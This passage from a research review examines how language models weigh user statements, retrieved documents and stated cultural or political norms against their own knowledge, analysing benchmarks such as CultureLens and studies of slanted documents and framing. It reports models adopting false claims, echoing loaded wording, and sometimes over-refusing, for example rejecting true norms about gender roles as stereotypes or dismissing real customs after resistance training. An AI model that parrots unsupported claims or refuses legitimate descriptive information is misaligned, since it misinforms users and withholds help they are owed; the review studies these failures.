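The document's claim had more influence than the user's in 39 of 54 combinations of model and dataset. On average, models kept a correct answer 41% of the time when a user contradicted it and 31% of the time when a document did. The claims were the same, so the models were responding to whether the claim was labeled as a user's or a document's.

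In the Llama family, post-training shifted models from preferring users to preferring documents. In *Memory vs. Context?*, post-training had no consistent effect on whether models relied on the context or their memory. It reduced reliance on memory by an average of 12.7 points in Qwen3 but increased it by 20.9 points in the Instruct version of Ministral 3.

Li and colleagues call a model "impressionable" if it accepts at least half of the correct claims that contradict its wrong answers, but keeps fewer than half of its right answers when wrong claims contradict them. Between 67% and 96% of the models they tested were impressionable, depending on the dataset and the source. The models were mostly from 2024 and 2025, and the largest open ones had 70 billion parameters, so current systems may be better at telling correct claims from wrong ones.

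### What a comparison of facts and norms must hold equal

Suppose a researcher finds that a model adopts 55% of claims that contradict its factual answers but only 35% of claims that contradict its normative defaults. Normative defaults may be harder to override than factual answers, but at least five other differences could produce the same gap.

**Prior confidence** alone could make a model adopt fewer false claims about norms than about facts. GPT-5.1 adopted false answers for 33.1% of the questions it knew and 76.4% of those it didn't. If it knew the answers to half of the factual questions, it would adopt about 55% of the false claims about them. If it knew the answers to 95% of the norm questions, it would adopt about 35%, even if it treated norms exactly like facts. When a question is evaluative, researchers can't define "knowing" a norm by a correct answer, but they can ask each question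 in several wordings, as Sun and colleagues did, and compare facts and norms on which the model is equally consistent.

Differences in **plausibility** are easy to confuse with the difference between facts and norms. A false film director is usually a plausible candidate, but a page that contradicts a moral commonplace, for example by praising cruelty, may seem as absurd as the dance party on Phobos. GPT-5.2's memory-only score differed by 38 points between plausible and implausible contradictions, so if the factual and normative contradictions aren't equally plausible, that mismatch could easily exceed the real effect of testing norms instead of facts. A report that courts now prefer "Judge" is a fair match for a report of a new office-holder, but a report that they now prefer "Your Grace" is too implausible. Researchers could check the match by asking people or the model how likely each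 rival answer is before showing any page.

Facts and norms tend to differ in the **number of sources** available, because many pages about old norms remain. When Wu and colleagues added four related documents to the altered one, GPT-4o's adoption of the wrong answer fell from 58.2% to 38.3%. A study that gave one page for each fact but five search results for each norm could therefore make norms look more resistant. Copies of the same claim could have the opposite effect. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that 13 models ranked sources by credibility in much the same order, but that repeating a claim from low-credibility sources could reverse their preference. Source labels also need to match, since a model may accept a factual claim from a document more readily than a norm claim from a user.

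Researchers may unintentionally give factual and normative questions different **task instructions**. They often ask the model to use the retrieved text when answering a factual question, while a question like "Do you think it's rude to call a judge 'Madam'?" asks for the model's own view. When the instruction changed in this way, GPT-5.5 went from following the document every time to following it 6.1% of the time. Researchers should therefore give both kinds of question the same instruction about which source to use.

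**Answer format** can create a difference even if the page has the same influence. Suppose a model that must choose keeps its default 40% of the time and adopts the page's answer 60% of the time. On norm questions it may also answer "it depends", and half of the adoptions become hedged answers of this kind. Adoption then falls to 30%, and the memorization ratio, which leaves out hedged answers, rises from 40% to 57%. Similarly, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was given Lai and Huang's checking prompt, 243 of the 247 answers that stopped repeating a false claim became refusals.

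Using a language model to grade free-text answers creates a further problem. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes marked an answer wrong for repeating a passage that contradicted its own knowledge. A grader with the same normative defaults as the model under test might likewise penalize answers that follow the passage. Researchers could avoid this by offering the same fixed options, including "uncertain", for questions about facts and norms, provided they also ask each question in more than one wording.

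## CultureLens: true and false statements of a country's norms

The experiments described so far mostly changed facts, but in *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) changed norms. They gave three open-weight models true and false statements about what people in a country do, and compared the resulting advice with the advice the models gave when told only the country.

CultureLens is a benchmark of 9,261 scenarios from 75 countries. Its norms come from the Cultural Atlas, an online collection of country profiles. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large language model, extracted individual norms from the profiles and, for each norm, wrote a scenario, a contradictory norm and two possible answers.

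In one scenario, a guest at a birthday party hands the host a wrapped present, and the model has to say what the host should do with it. According to the Atlas, Indonesians don't open gifts immediately, so the reference answer is to set the present aside. The contradictory norm is that Indonesians do open gifts immediately, so its answer is to open the present right away. Both norms are descriptive claims about what Indonesians do.

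The researchers tested eight conditions. A scenario could come with:

- no evidence
- the country, a relevant value or the true norm alone
- the country with the value, the true norm or both
- the country with the contradictory norm

A value here is a general statement, for example that it is important to avoid offending others. Only 3,495 scenarios had one.

Each model chose between the two prepared answers in one format and gave advice freely in another. Two other language models judged whether the free-form advice was aligned with the Atlas, partially aligned or misaligned, without knowing which evidence the model had seen. About 86% of the time, they agreed with human annotators on whether an answer was aligned.

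The share of free answers that the judges marked as aligned was:

| Evidence supplied | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen-3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.7% | 40.4% | 51.9% |
| Country | 58.2% | 63.2% | 74.5% |
| True norm, no country | 76.0% | 77.4% | 82.4% |
| Country and true norm | 92.6% | 93.1% | 95.5% |
| Country and contradictory norm | 17.6% | 16.2% | 42.9% |

When given the contradictory norm, all three models did worse than with no evidence. They also chose the right prepared answer 29% to 44% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

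The answer format also mattered. In 23.7% of scenarios, Llama chose the right option despite the contradictory norm but did not give aligned advice when it answered freely. A multiple-choice test would therefore make Llama look less compliant than it is in conversation.

### True norms that differ from the default

When no country was named, the models' advice fitted Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States 22 to 26 points better than it fitted other countries. The models' normative defaults are fairly definite. Arif and colleagues read 45 of the misaligned answers for other countries, and all but one recommended a specific practice that conflicted with the local one, such as calling a colleague by first name or filling a silence in a meeting.

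The models usually followed a true norm that matched their default. When a true norm from a non-Anglophone country differed from their default, they followed it only 61–67% of the time if the prompt didn't name the country. Naming the country raised this to 88–92%.

Many of the refusals behind the lower figures were reasonable rather than stubborn, because a descriptive norm claim is incomplete unless the reader knows which group it describes. For example, one true norm for Samoa is that most people point with their chin. When the prompt didn't mention Samoa, the sentence read as a claim about people in general, and Gemma called it a trick question. Gemma accepted it once the prompt named the country.

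Other refusals are harder to defend. In a small sample of answers, all three models described norms about gender roles as outdated stereotypes. Rejecting a statement that a practice exists because the practice seems objectionable confuses a descriptive claim with an evaluative one. It also causes practical problems, because users often describe their own customs without saying where they live.

### Contradictory norms

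Llama's fall from 58.2% to 17.6% shows how much a false statement can lower its score, but it doesn't measure over-compliance, because many of the "contradictory" norms contradicted only the Atlas and not the model's defaults. If Llama's default answer was already that Indonesians open gifts immediately, the false norm would agree with it.

A better comparison uses only cases in which the stated norm opposed the answer the model gave when told just the country. In those cases, all three models adopted about 85% of true norms. Llama adopted 74.2% of false ones, Gemma 77.4% and Qwen 48.9%. All three therefore distinguished true norms from false ones to some extent, Qwen much more than the others.

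These figures slightly overstate how often the models adopted false norms, because they count every answer that stopped being aligned. Across the whole benchmark, about 12% of Llama's non-aligned answers to contradictory prompts, and about 4% of Qwen's, didn't follow the false norm.

Even so, Llama and Gemma probably moved too far. Suppose a model is 90% sure that Indonesians set gifts aside. A contrary claim would need a likelihood ratio above 9 to change its best answer, more than the 8 assumed earlier for an unsigned guide to court etiquette. The norms in CultureLens were single sentences with no source.

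However, a model might accept the sentence as a premise of the scenario. Qwen often seems to have done this. In a sample of 15 answers in which it followed a contradictory norm despite having correct knowledge of the real one, 12 attributed the norm to the prompt. In an answer about Egypt, Qwen described the usual family structure and then wrote that "your prompt explicitly overrides this general cultural norm". This is a sensible response to a hypothetical, but the judges would count it as a failure.

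Llama more often presented the false norm as true, which would misinform a user who was unsure about the custom. It did so in 12 of its 15 sampled answers. For example, it answered that declining a second helping in Sweden is polite when given only the country, but impolite when given the contradictory norm. When it chose between prepared answers, its output sometimes included an invented reason, such as the claim that men in Spain avoid shaking hands with the left hand because people consider it unclean.

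In CultureLens, Llama and Gemma adopted false norms less often than GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted one-sentence false facts in Jeripity Venkata's tests. But the two studies used different models, prompts and answer formats, and CultureLens has no matching set of factual questions.

### Knowledge that the model has but doesn't use

A model may give wrong advice because it never learned the right custom, or because it learned the custom but followed the prompt instead. Arif and colleagues examined the models' internal processing to distinguish between these explanations.

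A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers, called a state, for every word or word fragment. The researchers recorded the state just before the first word of an answer and trained a probe, a simple statistical model, to predict from it whether the language model would resist the contradictory norm and give aligned advice. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probes scored 0.79 for Llama, 0.84 for Gemma and 0.92 for Qwen, so the state largely reflects the outcome before the language model writes anything.

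The probes did almost as well on only the scenarios that the model had answered correctly when given just the country, so they must have detected more than whether the model had learned the custom. Probes trained on prompts with the contradictory norm but no country scored 0.75 to 0.84, so most of what predicted resistance did not depend on comparing the norm with the country.

A probe shows only that information is present, so the researchers also intervened with an attention knockout. Attention is the mechanism models use to draw information from earlier words, and the knockout stopped the answer from drawing on the words of the norm. When the researchers blocked attention to the norm in every layer, Llama's resistance rose from 18.0% to 58.0% and Gemma's from 14.2% to 66.5%. These figures nearly match the 58.8% and 68.0% that the models scored on the same scenarios with no norm in the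 prompt.

Most of the effect came from a few middle layers. Blocking only layers 12 to 15 of Llama's 32 produced 73% of the effect, and blocking layers 18 to 23 of Gemma's 48 produced 86%. Blocking an equally wide band of later layers did almost nothing.

Qwen's design doesn't allow this intervention in most layers, so the researchers used norm erasure, which replaces the states at the norm's words at a chosen layer with the average state of the words describing the situation. Later layers could then use the norm only if information about it had already reached the states at other words. Erasing the norm after layer 24 of 64 raised Qwen's resistance from 47.0% to 76.5%, while erasing it after layer 36 raised resistance only to 54.5%.

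Finally, they split the scenarios by whether the model had answered correctly when given only the country. In scenarios Llama had answered correctly, it resisted 25.5% of contradictory norms normally and 88.9% with the norm blocked in every layer. In the others, blocking raised resistance only from 7.3% to 13.9%. Gemma showed the same pattern. The researchers conclude that the models still have the right answer but the stated norm overrides it.

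The conclusion is sound, but the knockout supports it less than it seems to. Blocking a sentence in every layer is close to deleting it, so we would expect the old answer to return. A prompt also can't remove what the model learned, because it doesn't change the model's weights. The simplest evidence for overriding is that Llama answered 5,362 scenarios correctly from the country alone and then resisted the contradictory norm in only about a quarter of them.

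Erasure interventions showed that models take in true and contradictory norms at the same depth, which suggests that they don't screen out false norms before using them. They could still compare a norm with their own knowledge while processing it, and Qwen seems to. An internal difference between the responses to true and contradictory norms for the same country predicted resistance with a score of 0.73 in Qwen, but only 0.58 in the other two models.

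Prior knowledge also has some influence in all three models, although Llama and Gemma apparently give it too little weight. When a model answered correctly given only the country, its odds of resisting were 3.2 to 3.5 times as high, a larger effect than that of any other predictor the researchers tested.

### Source, doubt and position

Arif and colleagues next kept the words of each contradictory norm the same and changed how they presented it. The share of answers that resisted was:

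| Presentation of the contradictory norm | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| "According to a guide to local customs" | 6.5% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| No source | 18.0% | 15.2% | 48.0% |
| "Someone told me this" | 30.5% | 45.0% | 86.0% |
| No source, but stated ahead of the country's name | 38.8% | 43.5% | 80.5% |
| No source, with "I am not sure this is right" added | 43.2% | 59.5% | 91.0% |

The models were right to defer more to a guide than to hearsay, since a guide is better evidence. Some deference is also reasonable because the reference answers came from this kind of source. But resisting only 5% to 7.5% of the time is very little when the guide is unnamed and the model's own answer is often correct. If a model gives its answer a 90% probability and the guide favors the opposing answer with a likelihood ratio of 8, the model should narrowly keep its answer.

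The user's doubt had an even larger effect than hearsay, though someone who isn't sure about a custom provides hardly any evidence against it. The doubt may lead the model to treat the norm as a claim to check rather than a premise. If so, models complied with plainly stated norms partly because of how they interpreted the task, as they did on factual questions.

When the user questioned the false norm, Qwen scored higher than the roughly 75% it reached with no norm, probably because even a false norm identifies the behaviour the question is about. In a sample of partially aligned answers where the model was given only the country, most were accurate about the country but left out the relevant custom. Asking whether Indonesians really open gifts immediately makes that omission less likely.

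The effect of position is the clearest sign that the models weigh evidence poorly. Moving the norm from after the country to before it raised resistance by 21 to 33 points, though the evidence was the same. Llama 2 7B and PaLM 2 had shown a similar preference for the last passage on factual questions.

Arif and colleagues infer that models are least able to reject errors in retrieved documents, because such documents come with an apparent source. This is plausible, but they tested a phrase in the user's message rather than a retrieved page. A real page has a publisher and often a date, and it may include reasons or signs of poor quality. *NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested actual retrieval, although it didn't use false norms. It gave a small Qwen model three norms that a search had selected from about 2,000. On CultureBank, a set of questions seeking cultural advice, the share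 of answers that mentioned any relevant reference norm fell from 81.3% without retrieval to 45.3% or 50.1%, depending on the search method. The model may have built its answers around retrieved norms that didn't apply, so over-compliance can be a problem even when every statement on a page is true.

### Training models to resist, and what happens when a norm changes

Arif and colleagues then tried to fix the problem by fine-tuning the models on 5,984 scenarios from 67 countries, keeping eight other countries for testing. One version of each model learned to give the right advice when told only the country. Another also trained on prompts with values, true norms and contradictory norms. When a prompt contained a contradictory norm, the sample answer corrected it before giving advice.

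For the countries used in training, the shares of aligned answers on new scenarios were:

| Model | Training | Country only | With true norm | With contradictory norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 58.6% | 93.3% | 17.3% |
| Llama | Country only | 70.4% | 99.6% | 5.7% |
| Llama | With contradictory norms | 70.1% | 86.9% | 85.4% |
| Gemma | None | 63.9% | 93.5% | 16.8% |
| Gemma | Country only | 73.9% | 99.8% | 4.0% |
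| Gemma | With contradictory norms | 71.5% | 88.5% | 87.6% |
| Qwen | None | 73.7% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| Qwen | Country only | 78.2% | 100.0% | 15.3% |
| Qwen | With contradictory norms | 76.8% | 90.0% | 92.4% |

Teaching the models more about each country made them follow false norms more often. Adding contradictory norms to the training reversed this. The models then resisted false norms just as often, 86% to 93% of the time, for the eight countries they hadn't trained on, so they had learned something general about handling stated norms. However, they gave fewer aligned answers when the stated norms were true, a drop of 5 to 7 points.

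The harm could be much greater for norm updates. Suppose a user tells the trained model that people in English courts now address district judges as "Judge". The model's default is still "Madam", so the update looks like the contradictory norms it was trained to correct. The training prompts contain no dates or sources that would help it distinguish an outdated default from a false statement. None of the eight conditions includes a norm that has changed since the models' training, so the benchmark can't measure how often this would happen.

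The published figures allow a rough estimate of the failure rate in a milder case, where the norm is true but the model couldn't produce it from the country alone. Before fine-tuning, such norms accounted for about four-fifths of the failures to follow a true norm. After training with contradictory norms, Llama failed to follow 13.1% of true norms. If four-fifths of those failures, or about 10.5 percentage points, still came from the 29.9% of scenarios that it couldn't answer from the country alone, it failed in about 35% of those scenarios. The same calculation gives roughly a third for Gemma and Qwen. Before the training, the figure was about 15% for all three models.

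The model would probably handle genuine updates less well, because it has a definite memory that contradicts them. If it treats them exactly like the false norms in training, it will reject most of them.

There is some reason to doubt that a trained model would reject a real court notice. The trained models resisted contradictory norms more often than they gave the right advice from the country alone. Llama, for example, resisted 85.4% of the time but gave the right advice from the country alone only 70.1% of the time. The false norm may have helped, since it shows which behaviour is at issue and the right advice is usually the opposite. But the models still had to recognize the norm as false, sometimes without having shown that they knew the true one. They may have relied on features of the false sentences that DeepSeek wrote. A real court notice wouldn't have those features, so a model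 relying on them might accept it.

Two of the researchers' observations suggest that the risk is real. They report that training with contradictory norms made models less willing to follow a genuine request from someone in the scenario, such as a host who asks a guest to keep their shoes on. They also warn that a model trained to resist could dismiss a person describing a real custom of their own community.

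A fairer test would include both dated notices of real changes and false notices of the same style and quality. Training only on false claims rewards a model for relying on its memory, while training on both might teach it to examine the evidence for a claim.

Every reference answer comes from the Cultural Atlas, which describes norms for whole countries. If young people in Indonesian cities now open gifts right away, a model that accepts a report of this would be marked wrong even though the report is true. Human annotators gave the scenarios high ratings for how well they reflected the Atlas, but they didn't check whether the Atlas describes the countries accurately. The prompts were also all in English.

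The three models have between 8 and 27 billion parameters, and Arif and colleagues note that larger or proprietary models may resist more. Qwen was both the largest and the most resistant, but the study tested only one model from each family, so Qwen's greater resistance could easily have nothing to do with its size.

### Reasoning models and norms that nobody states

In *Reasoning Shapes Alignment*, Wang, Zhu and Sang (2025) tested three small models that reason before answering, all derived from DeepSeek-R1, on questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's attitudes. The models first inferred general norms from a few survey answers, such as that religious belief strongly influences Americans' values. They were then given these norms and answered other questions as a person from one of 18 countries.

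Scores measured how close the answers came to each country's majority response, with 100 as a perfect match. The best method for generating norms raised the reasoning models' scores from 61.2 to 61.7, from 64.1 to 65.8 and from 65.6 to 68.2. Non-reasoning models gained nearly as much. With the same norms, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model without reasoning gained 2.3 points, and its reasoning counterpart gained 2.7.

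These gains are much smaller than the effect of a true norm in CultureLens, probably because a general statement about religion doesn't settle most survey questions. The scores also measure distance from a majority answer, so the two effects aren't directly comparable. Because Wang and colleagues didn't supply false norms, their results can't show whether reasoning helps a model decide which norms to accept.

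One CultureLens example shows a model's default interfering with a descriptive question. The survey asks whether respondents would object to having drug addicts as neighbours, and most Americans say they would. When the original reasoning model was asked to answer as an American, its reasoning mentioned empathy, and it chose the opposite answer. But the prompt also told it to answer "according to your own value system", which partly justifies an answer based on the model's own values.

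A page can also show how people behave without stating any norm. In a transcript of a recent hearing, for example, every advocate might call the district judge "Judge". To learn from it, a model would have to infer which habits the court expects and which belong to individual speakers.

Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, found that models are bad at learning a group's hidden norms. They added a small Gemma model to a group of agents discussing exam questions. The group followed an arbitrary norm, such as including a certain symbol in every message, and refused to share their reasoning with the newcomer if it broke the norm. The newcomer largely failed to learn the norm when it had only a memory of past discussions, even when it ran on Claude Sonnet instead. It did better when a separate component studied the group and edited the newcomer's messages to fit in.

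The researchers then gave individual group members habits that nobody enforced. Systems that followed the real norm better also copied more of these irrelevant habits. In one case, the real norm was to include a symbol, but the system concluded that every message also needed a triangle, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish".

The systems kept copying group members' habits even when doing so left less room for the task. The researchers limited messages to 200 words and gave group members habits that used up much of that limit, such as writing a sonnet before answering. When the editing component used Gemma 4 31B, both task performance and norm-following fell by more than half. This over-compliance differs from following a false statement, because the systems treated mere habits as rules. The norms were deliberately arbitrary, so the models had no default to weigh against them.

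Stronger models may copy less indiscriminately. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests models in a simulated community with 50 hidden norms about matters such as which door to use. It retested GPT-5.6 Sol on the eight norms the model had followed perfectly, this time giving all the other agents an unrelated habit. GPT-5.6 Sol still performed perfectly on six of the eight and never mistook the habit for the norm. These eight were its easiest norms, so it might do worse on others.

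Its larger weakness was in learning from other agents' behaviour. Across the 50 norms, GPT-5.6 Sol completed its task without a violation 44.0% of the time when it had to infer the norm, and 90.7% when the researchers stated it. In one run, it assumed that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. Other agents made 173 moves that broke this supposed rule without penalty, but the model dropped the assumption only after it was penalised itself. A model like this might adopt "Judge" from one sentence in an unsigned guide, yet learn little from many transcripts in which everyone already says it.

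## Politically slanted documents supplied to the model

A political document usually argues for a side, which makes it harder to tell what a model has done with it. Suppose a search returns an article claiming that hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, saves COVID-19 patients when doctors combine it with azithromycin, an antibiotic. A model that has read the article could respond in three ways that an automatic score may confuse:

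- **Reporting:** it tells the user that the researchers found fewer deaths among treated patients.
- **Copying:** it reuses the article's words and phrases, whatever it concludes.
- **Endorsing:** it tells the user that the treatment works.

A model replaces its own judgment with an article's only when it endorses what the article says. It can accurately report a bad article's claims without endorsing them. It can also spread a slant without changing its position if it copies an article's wording, for example by picking up "illegal immigrants" from one page and "undocumented migrants" from another.

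### Research articles about COVID-19 treatments

Salari, Nunes Delfino and colleagues (2026) collected 1,117 academic articles from 2020 to 2022 for *Uncovering Ideological Bias in RAG with Lexical Multidimensional Analysis*. A minority of the articles promoted treatments that health regulators hadn't approved. The rest came from LitCovid, a database run by the US National Institutes of Health.

The researchers classified the texts by their vocabulary, in four steps:

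1. They extracted the words that were unusually common in one group of articles compared with the other.
2. They looked for pairs of words that often occurred within four words of each other, such as "hydroxychloroquine" and "azithromycin", and kept the top 500 pairs from each group.
3. They used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding variables that vary together, to identify sets of pairs that tended to appear in the same articles. Each set defined a dimension with two ends.
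4. An expert read the articles that scored highest and lowest on each dimension and described the discourse at each end.

The 30 articles came from both ends of three dimensions, five from each end. The articles at three of the six ends promoted unapproved treatments. Those at the other three concerned mental health, research ethics and data sharing.

The word "ideologies" is a stretch for these six. On the first dimension, the opposite of promoting hydroxychloroquine is studying the pandemic's effect on mental health, which is a different subject rather than a different view. *How Temperature Shapes Ideological Discourse in Retrieval-Augmented Generation?* (Salari, Amamou and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same dimensions, lists the word pairs behind each one. The strongest pairs for research ethics include "translation" with "omissions" and "reliability" with "warrant", which look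 like fragments of a publisher's legal disclaimer.

For each question, the system searched only the articles from one end and gave the model the three most relevant passages, so the retrieved text never included both sides. The plain prompt told the model to use only the retrieved text and ignore its own knowledge. The enhanced prompt let the model use its own knowledge and told it to answer "based on a particular ideology". It supplied a label, a description and typical vocabulary for that ideology, and required the answer to reflect them.

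Neither prompt lets the model determine how much weight to give the article. Under the plain prompt, a model that relies on the article is just following instructions, and GPT-5.5 followed a false document every time when Jeripity Venkata gave it a similar instruction. The enhanced prompt goes further and tells the model to take a side. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) makes the same point about requests for persuasive writing, where a stance score mostly measures compliance with the request.

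### What the similarity score measured

Salari and colleagues measured ideological alignment by cosine similarity. They turned the model's answers into one list of numbers, a, and the articles into another, b, and calculated:

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The result is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. In the semantic version, a small language model produced the lists, giving similar ones to texts with similar meanings. In the lexical version, each number reflected how often a word occurred, adjusted for how distinctive the word was.

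Four models each answered 36 questions five times. Averaged over the six ends, the semantic scores were:

| Model | Plain, no articles | Plain, with articles | Enhanced, no articles | Enhanced, with articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

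The articles raised every model's average score, and Qwen's rose most under the plain prompt. Salari and colleagues conclude that the models aligned with the ideology of the retrieved texts, and that the enhanced prompt strengthened this alignment. The average effect of adding articles roughly doubled under the enhanced prompt, from 0.05 to 0.10, but the second conclusion needs qualifying because about four-fifths of that increase came from lower scores without articles. With articles, the overall average rose only from 0.82 to 0.84.

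A bigger problem with the first conclusion is that an answer naturally becomes more similar to an article when the model has to base it on that article. Under the plain prompt, the similarity score rose most on average for the mental health articles, from 0.73 to 0.83, yet the questions there included how to cope with anxiety and stress, which offers hardly any controversial position to adopt. For the articles promoting hydroxychloroquine, the score on the same dimension rose less, from 0.80 to 0.87.

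The similarity score can fall even when a model starts to endorse a treatment. Salari and colleagues print two of Gemini's answers about hydroxychloroquine with azithromycin, both written without any retrieved articles. Gemini answered under the plain prompt that trials had shown no significant benefit, and under the enhanced prompt that the combination "has shown promise". Yet its similarity to the articles promoting hydroxychloroquine was 0.81 under the plain prompt and 0.75 under the enhanced one. These are only two answers, and each score covers 30, but they show how little the score reflects the position taken. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (2026) accordingly treats arguments for opposite sides of the same claim as hard cases for search by cosine similarity.

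The study therefore shows that answers come to resemble the articles, through some mixture of reporting and copying. The lexical score is closer to a measure of copying, but a faithful summary would raise it too. Neither score measures endorsement. Researchers could measure it by asking the same question with articles from each side and having people judge whether each answer asserts that the treatment works. That is a factual question, so even this result would bear only indirectly on norms.

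### Randomness and an instruction to stay neutral

In the follow-up, Salari and colleagues repeated the experiment at five sampling temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9. Temperature controls how often a model chooses a word other than the most likely one. With articles and the enhanced prompt, the average semantic similarity rose from 0.826 at a temperature of 0.1 to 0.835 at 0.5, then stayed about the same. They report a statistically significant effect and suggest that low temperatures suppress the transfer of ideology, but the difference was less than 0.01, which is small compared with the effect of the articles.

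They also found that similarity without articles rose sharply at temperature 0.3 under the plain prompt and then fell again. Qwen's score for the articles promoting hydroxychloroquine, for example, was 0.80 at 0.1, 0.90 at 0.3 and 0.82 at 0.5. The researchers suggest that a little randomness may temporarily improve alignment. But at 0.3, and at no other temperature, Qwen and both GPT models score almost the same without articles as with them, while Gemini does not, so a mix-up in the data seems more likely than an effect of temperature.

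A more useful addition was an instruction for GPT-4o mini to use the articles and the description of their ideology only as background and to remain strictly neutral. This lowered similarity, with the largest drop in the lexical score and the smallest in the semantic one, as we'd expect if the model used fewer of the articles' words while still discussing the same subject. Salari and colleagues acknowledge that similarity may not be enough to judge ideological alignment and that human evaluation may be necessary.

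### What models add to a news article

Researchers can also look for a surviving default in what a model adds to a document. *Directional Hallucinations* (Wang, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) used 21,727 US political news articles that experts had labelled left, centre or right. Llama 3 8B wrote one neutral question about each article. Llama and three other models were then told to answer it using only the article.

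An automatic checker marked each sentence of the answers as supported by the article, unverifiable from it or contradicted by it. Wang and colleagues counted unverifiable and contradicted sentences as hallucinations. These made up 7.8% of GPT-4o mini's sentences, about 14% of Llama's and Mistral 7B's, and 21.3% of DeepSeek 7B's. A second model, which they had trained on the articles' political labels, then classified the hallucinations as left- or right-leaning.

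It classified 67.5% of them as left-leaning. If the additions had simply continued the slant of the article, most of those written from right-leaning articles would have leaned right. Instead, the classifier labelled 63.2% of them as left-leaning, with little variation between models:

| Model | Unsupported sentences, right-leaning articles | Share of these classified as left-leaning |
|---|---|---|
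| DeepSeek 7B | 20.7% | 65.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 14.0% | 62.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.8% | 61.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 13.4% | 60.3% |

For left-leaning articles, the other published rates imply a share of about 70%, so the article's slant changed that share by only about seven points. The additions were also a small part of the answers. When GPT-4o mini answered from a right-leaning article, about 5% of its sentences were both unsupported and classified as left-leaning.

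Wang and colleagues interpret the pattern as evidence that the models learned left-leaning tendencies in training, which appear when a model's writing is no longer grounded in the article. Their measure of uncertainty, how widely each model spread its probability over possible next words, gives this some support. All three open models were less certain when writing unsupported sentences. In DeepSeek and Llama, unsupported sentences were also more likely to lean left when the model was less certain, as we'd expect if it used its default when the article gave little guidance. Mistral showed no such relationship.

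The study's weak point is its classifier, which had to label every sentence left or right, even those with no slant, and had been trained on whole articles rather than single sentences. It scored 0.74 on test articles, where 1 is perfect. Wang and colleagues correctly argue that random mistakes would hide a drift rather than create one, but they can't rule out that the classifier makes more mistakes in one direction. If it tends to label neutral sentences as left-leaning, that alone could produce much of the result. Classifying the supported sentences as well would have helped test this, because those should follow the article's slant.

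Even a real drift isn't necessarily stubbornness, since an unsupported sentence may contradict the article or add correct background, and the main results don't separate the two. The study can detect unfaithful reporting, and perhaps its direction, but not copying or endorsement, because the checker would mark a claim as supported whether the model attributed it to the article or stated it as fact.

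### Slanted wording in the user's question

In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring positions. They tested ten models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, on ten contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. They scored each response on a five-point scale, with higher scores meaning more support for the side they labelled "pro". The slanted text was in the user's question rather than in retrieved documents.

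One experiment changed only politically loaded terms. Models rated their agreement with a statement that the UK should give military assistance "to the Ukrainian government in response to Russia's unprovoked invasion". Another version replaced those terms with "the Kiev regime" and "Russia's special military operation". Agreement scores for the two wordings differed by 0.74 points, averaged over all models and over multiple-choice and written answers.

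The multiple-choice version measures something close to endorsement, because the model has to indicate whether it agrees with a policy. The seven open-weight models changed sides between the two wordings in 24.0% of multiple-choice pairs and 9.8% of written ones, or 16.9% overall. The three closed models changed sides in 4.2% of pairs overall. In the multiple-choice pairs, GPT-6 Luna changed sides 20.9% of the time, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each did so at most 0.9% of the time.

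Most of this movement looks like over-compliance. The term "Kiev regime" conveys the writer's attitude but gives hardly any evidence about whether Britain should send weapons. "Unprovoked" does make a claim that would matter if true, though the models had presumably already learned about the invasion.

In the other main experiment, the researchers changed the premise, and the average gap was larger, at 1.14 points. This figure is harder to interpret because a model could accept some opposing statements without contradicting itself. In the multiple-choice format, for example, one statement was that immigrants pay more in taxes than they receive in benefits, and an opposing one was that immigration lowers wages and takes jobs. The open-weight models agreed with both sets of statements in 19.9% of the combinations of topic and country, and these cases accounted for 38.0% of their multiple-choice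 gap.

The question in the written format, "How does immigration depress wages and take jobs from American workers?", assumed its premise. A model can answer it by explaining the usual argument, but a judge may score that explanation as opposition to immigration. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues note that these effects may come from engaging with a premise as well as endorsing it. The written answers therefore mix endorsing with something like reporting, and the researchers didn't measure copying separately in either format.

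They also compared the slanted questions with more neutral ones from national election surveys. Across nine models and both experiments, wording that favoured the "pro" side moved answers 0.74 points towards that side, while wording that favoured the other side moved them only 0.23 points the other way. Models also moved towards the "pro" side when the user claimed to be liberal, so they may have resisted wording that went against a liberal default. But the slanted questions weren't reworded versions of the survey questions, so differences between the questions could also explain the asymmetry.

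These numbers don't transfer directly to retrieved pages. A loaded term in a question suggests what the user believes, while the same term on a page suggests only what its writer believes, and models may respond differently to the two. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) tested 13 models. Kimi-K2.5 and GLM-4.7 were among the most responsive to a label giving the user's political identity but among the least responsive to an opinionated text with no identity attached. A model that adapts its answers to its user's politics could therefore be fairly resistant to a slanted article.

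Political pages contain arguments as well as loaded terms. *Echoes of Agreement* (2025) reports that models shifted their stance on political claims when the prompt included supporting or refuting arguments. Some changed sides on questions about punishment and civil obedience, but they hardly moved on claims about child abuse or pornography. The paper attributes this resistance to safety training. The difference may be reasonable, because a short argument should move a reader less on a settled moral question than on a disputed one.

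## The same social pressure applied to factual and moral questions

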